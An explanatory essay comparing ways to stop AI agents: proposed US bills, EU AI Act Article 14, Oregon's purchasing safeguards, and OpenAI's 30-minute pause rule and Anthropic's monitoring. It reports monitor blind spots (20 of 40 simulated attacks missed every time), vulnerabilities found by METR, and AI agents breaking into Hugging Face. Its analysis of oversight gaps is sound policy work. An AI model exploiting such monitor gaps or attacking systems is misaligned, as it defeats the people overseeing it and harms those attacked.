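The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to the credentials described earlier. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding the agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access "at any time", according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. Someone would still have to act to revoke access, but NIST could add expiry dates to the standards without another law. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy, Infoblox and Palo Alto Networks, which sell internet or security services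 and could gain business from it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause development of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new government department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody would have to detect a fault first. But the pause covers training, modification and the release of new systems, so models already on sale could apparently keep running. Opponents of AI could also easily prolong the pause by keeping the department short of staff. The bill has little chance of becoming law under the present administration, whose Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

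Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who can interrupt a high-risk system usually work for the organisation using it, which therefore holds the power to stop it. The article also requires shared approval for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. A missing confirmation blocks action on the match but doesn't stop the system.

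US states may be able to influence the same companies by setting conditions on what they buy. MeriTalk reports that in September Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. Purchase contracts already have end dates, so a state could require a new review before each renewal.

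### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI requires responders to pause an activity unless they can dismiss the alert about it within 30 minutes. This rule is closer to a default stop than most of these laws. According to Axios, the alerts come from a system that monitors the reasoning an agent writes out as it works.

Under this rule, a responder who can't tell what the agent is doing has to pause it, whereas someone with an ordinary kill switch might wait for proof. But the clock starts only when the monitor raises an alert, while a system with an expiring licence needs fresh permission even if nothing has looked wrong. The responders also carry out the pause themselves, so until OpenAI builds the automatic shutdown it is working towards, an alert that reaches nobody may not stop anything.

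OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the 30-minute rule would have left plenty of time. But OpenAI assessed its own system after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. Without an alert, those 20 would never have started a 30-minute clock. OpenAI's monitor may do better, and real attacks may be easier to spot than ones designed to test a monitor. An expiring licence would help with the missed attacks only if the renewal check used different evidence, since the same monitor would probably miss them again.

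Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert a person. The delay is a default stop on a small scale, but it happens only if the monitor notices something. Axios mentions no deadline after which Anthropic's staff must pause the whole system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

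At both companies, the people who answer the alert work for the developer. A responder at OpenAI who pauses a large training run on a false alarm may have to explain the cost to her managers, which brings back the operator's bias towards letting the system run. An outside evaluator with the power to order the pause would have less reason to hesitate.
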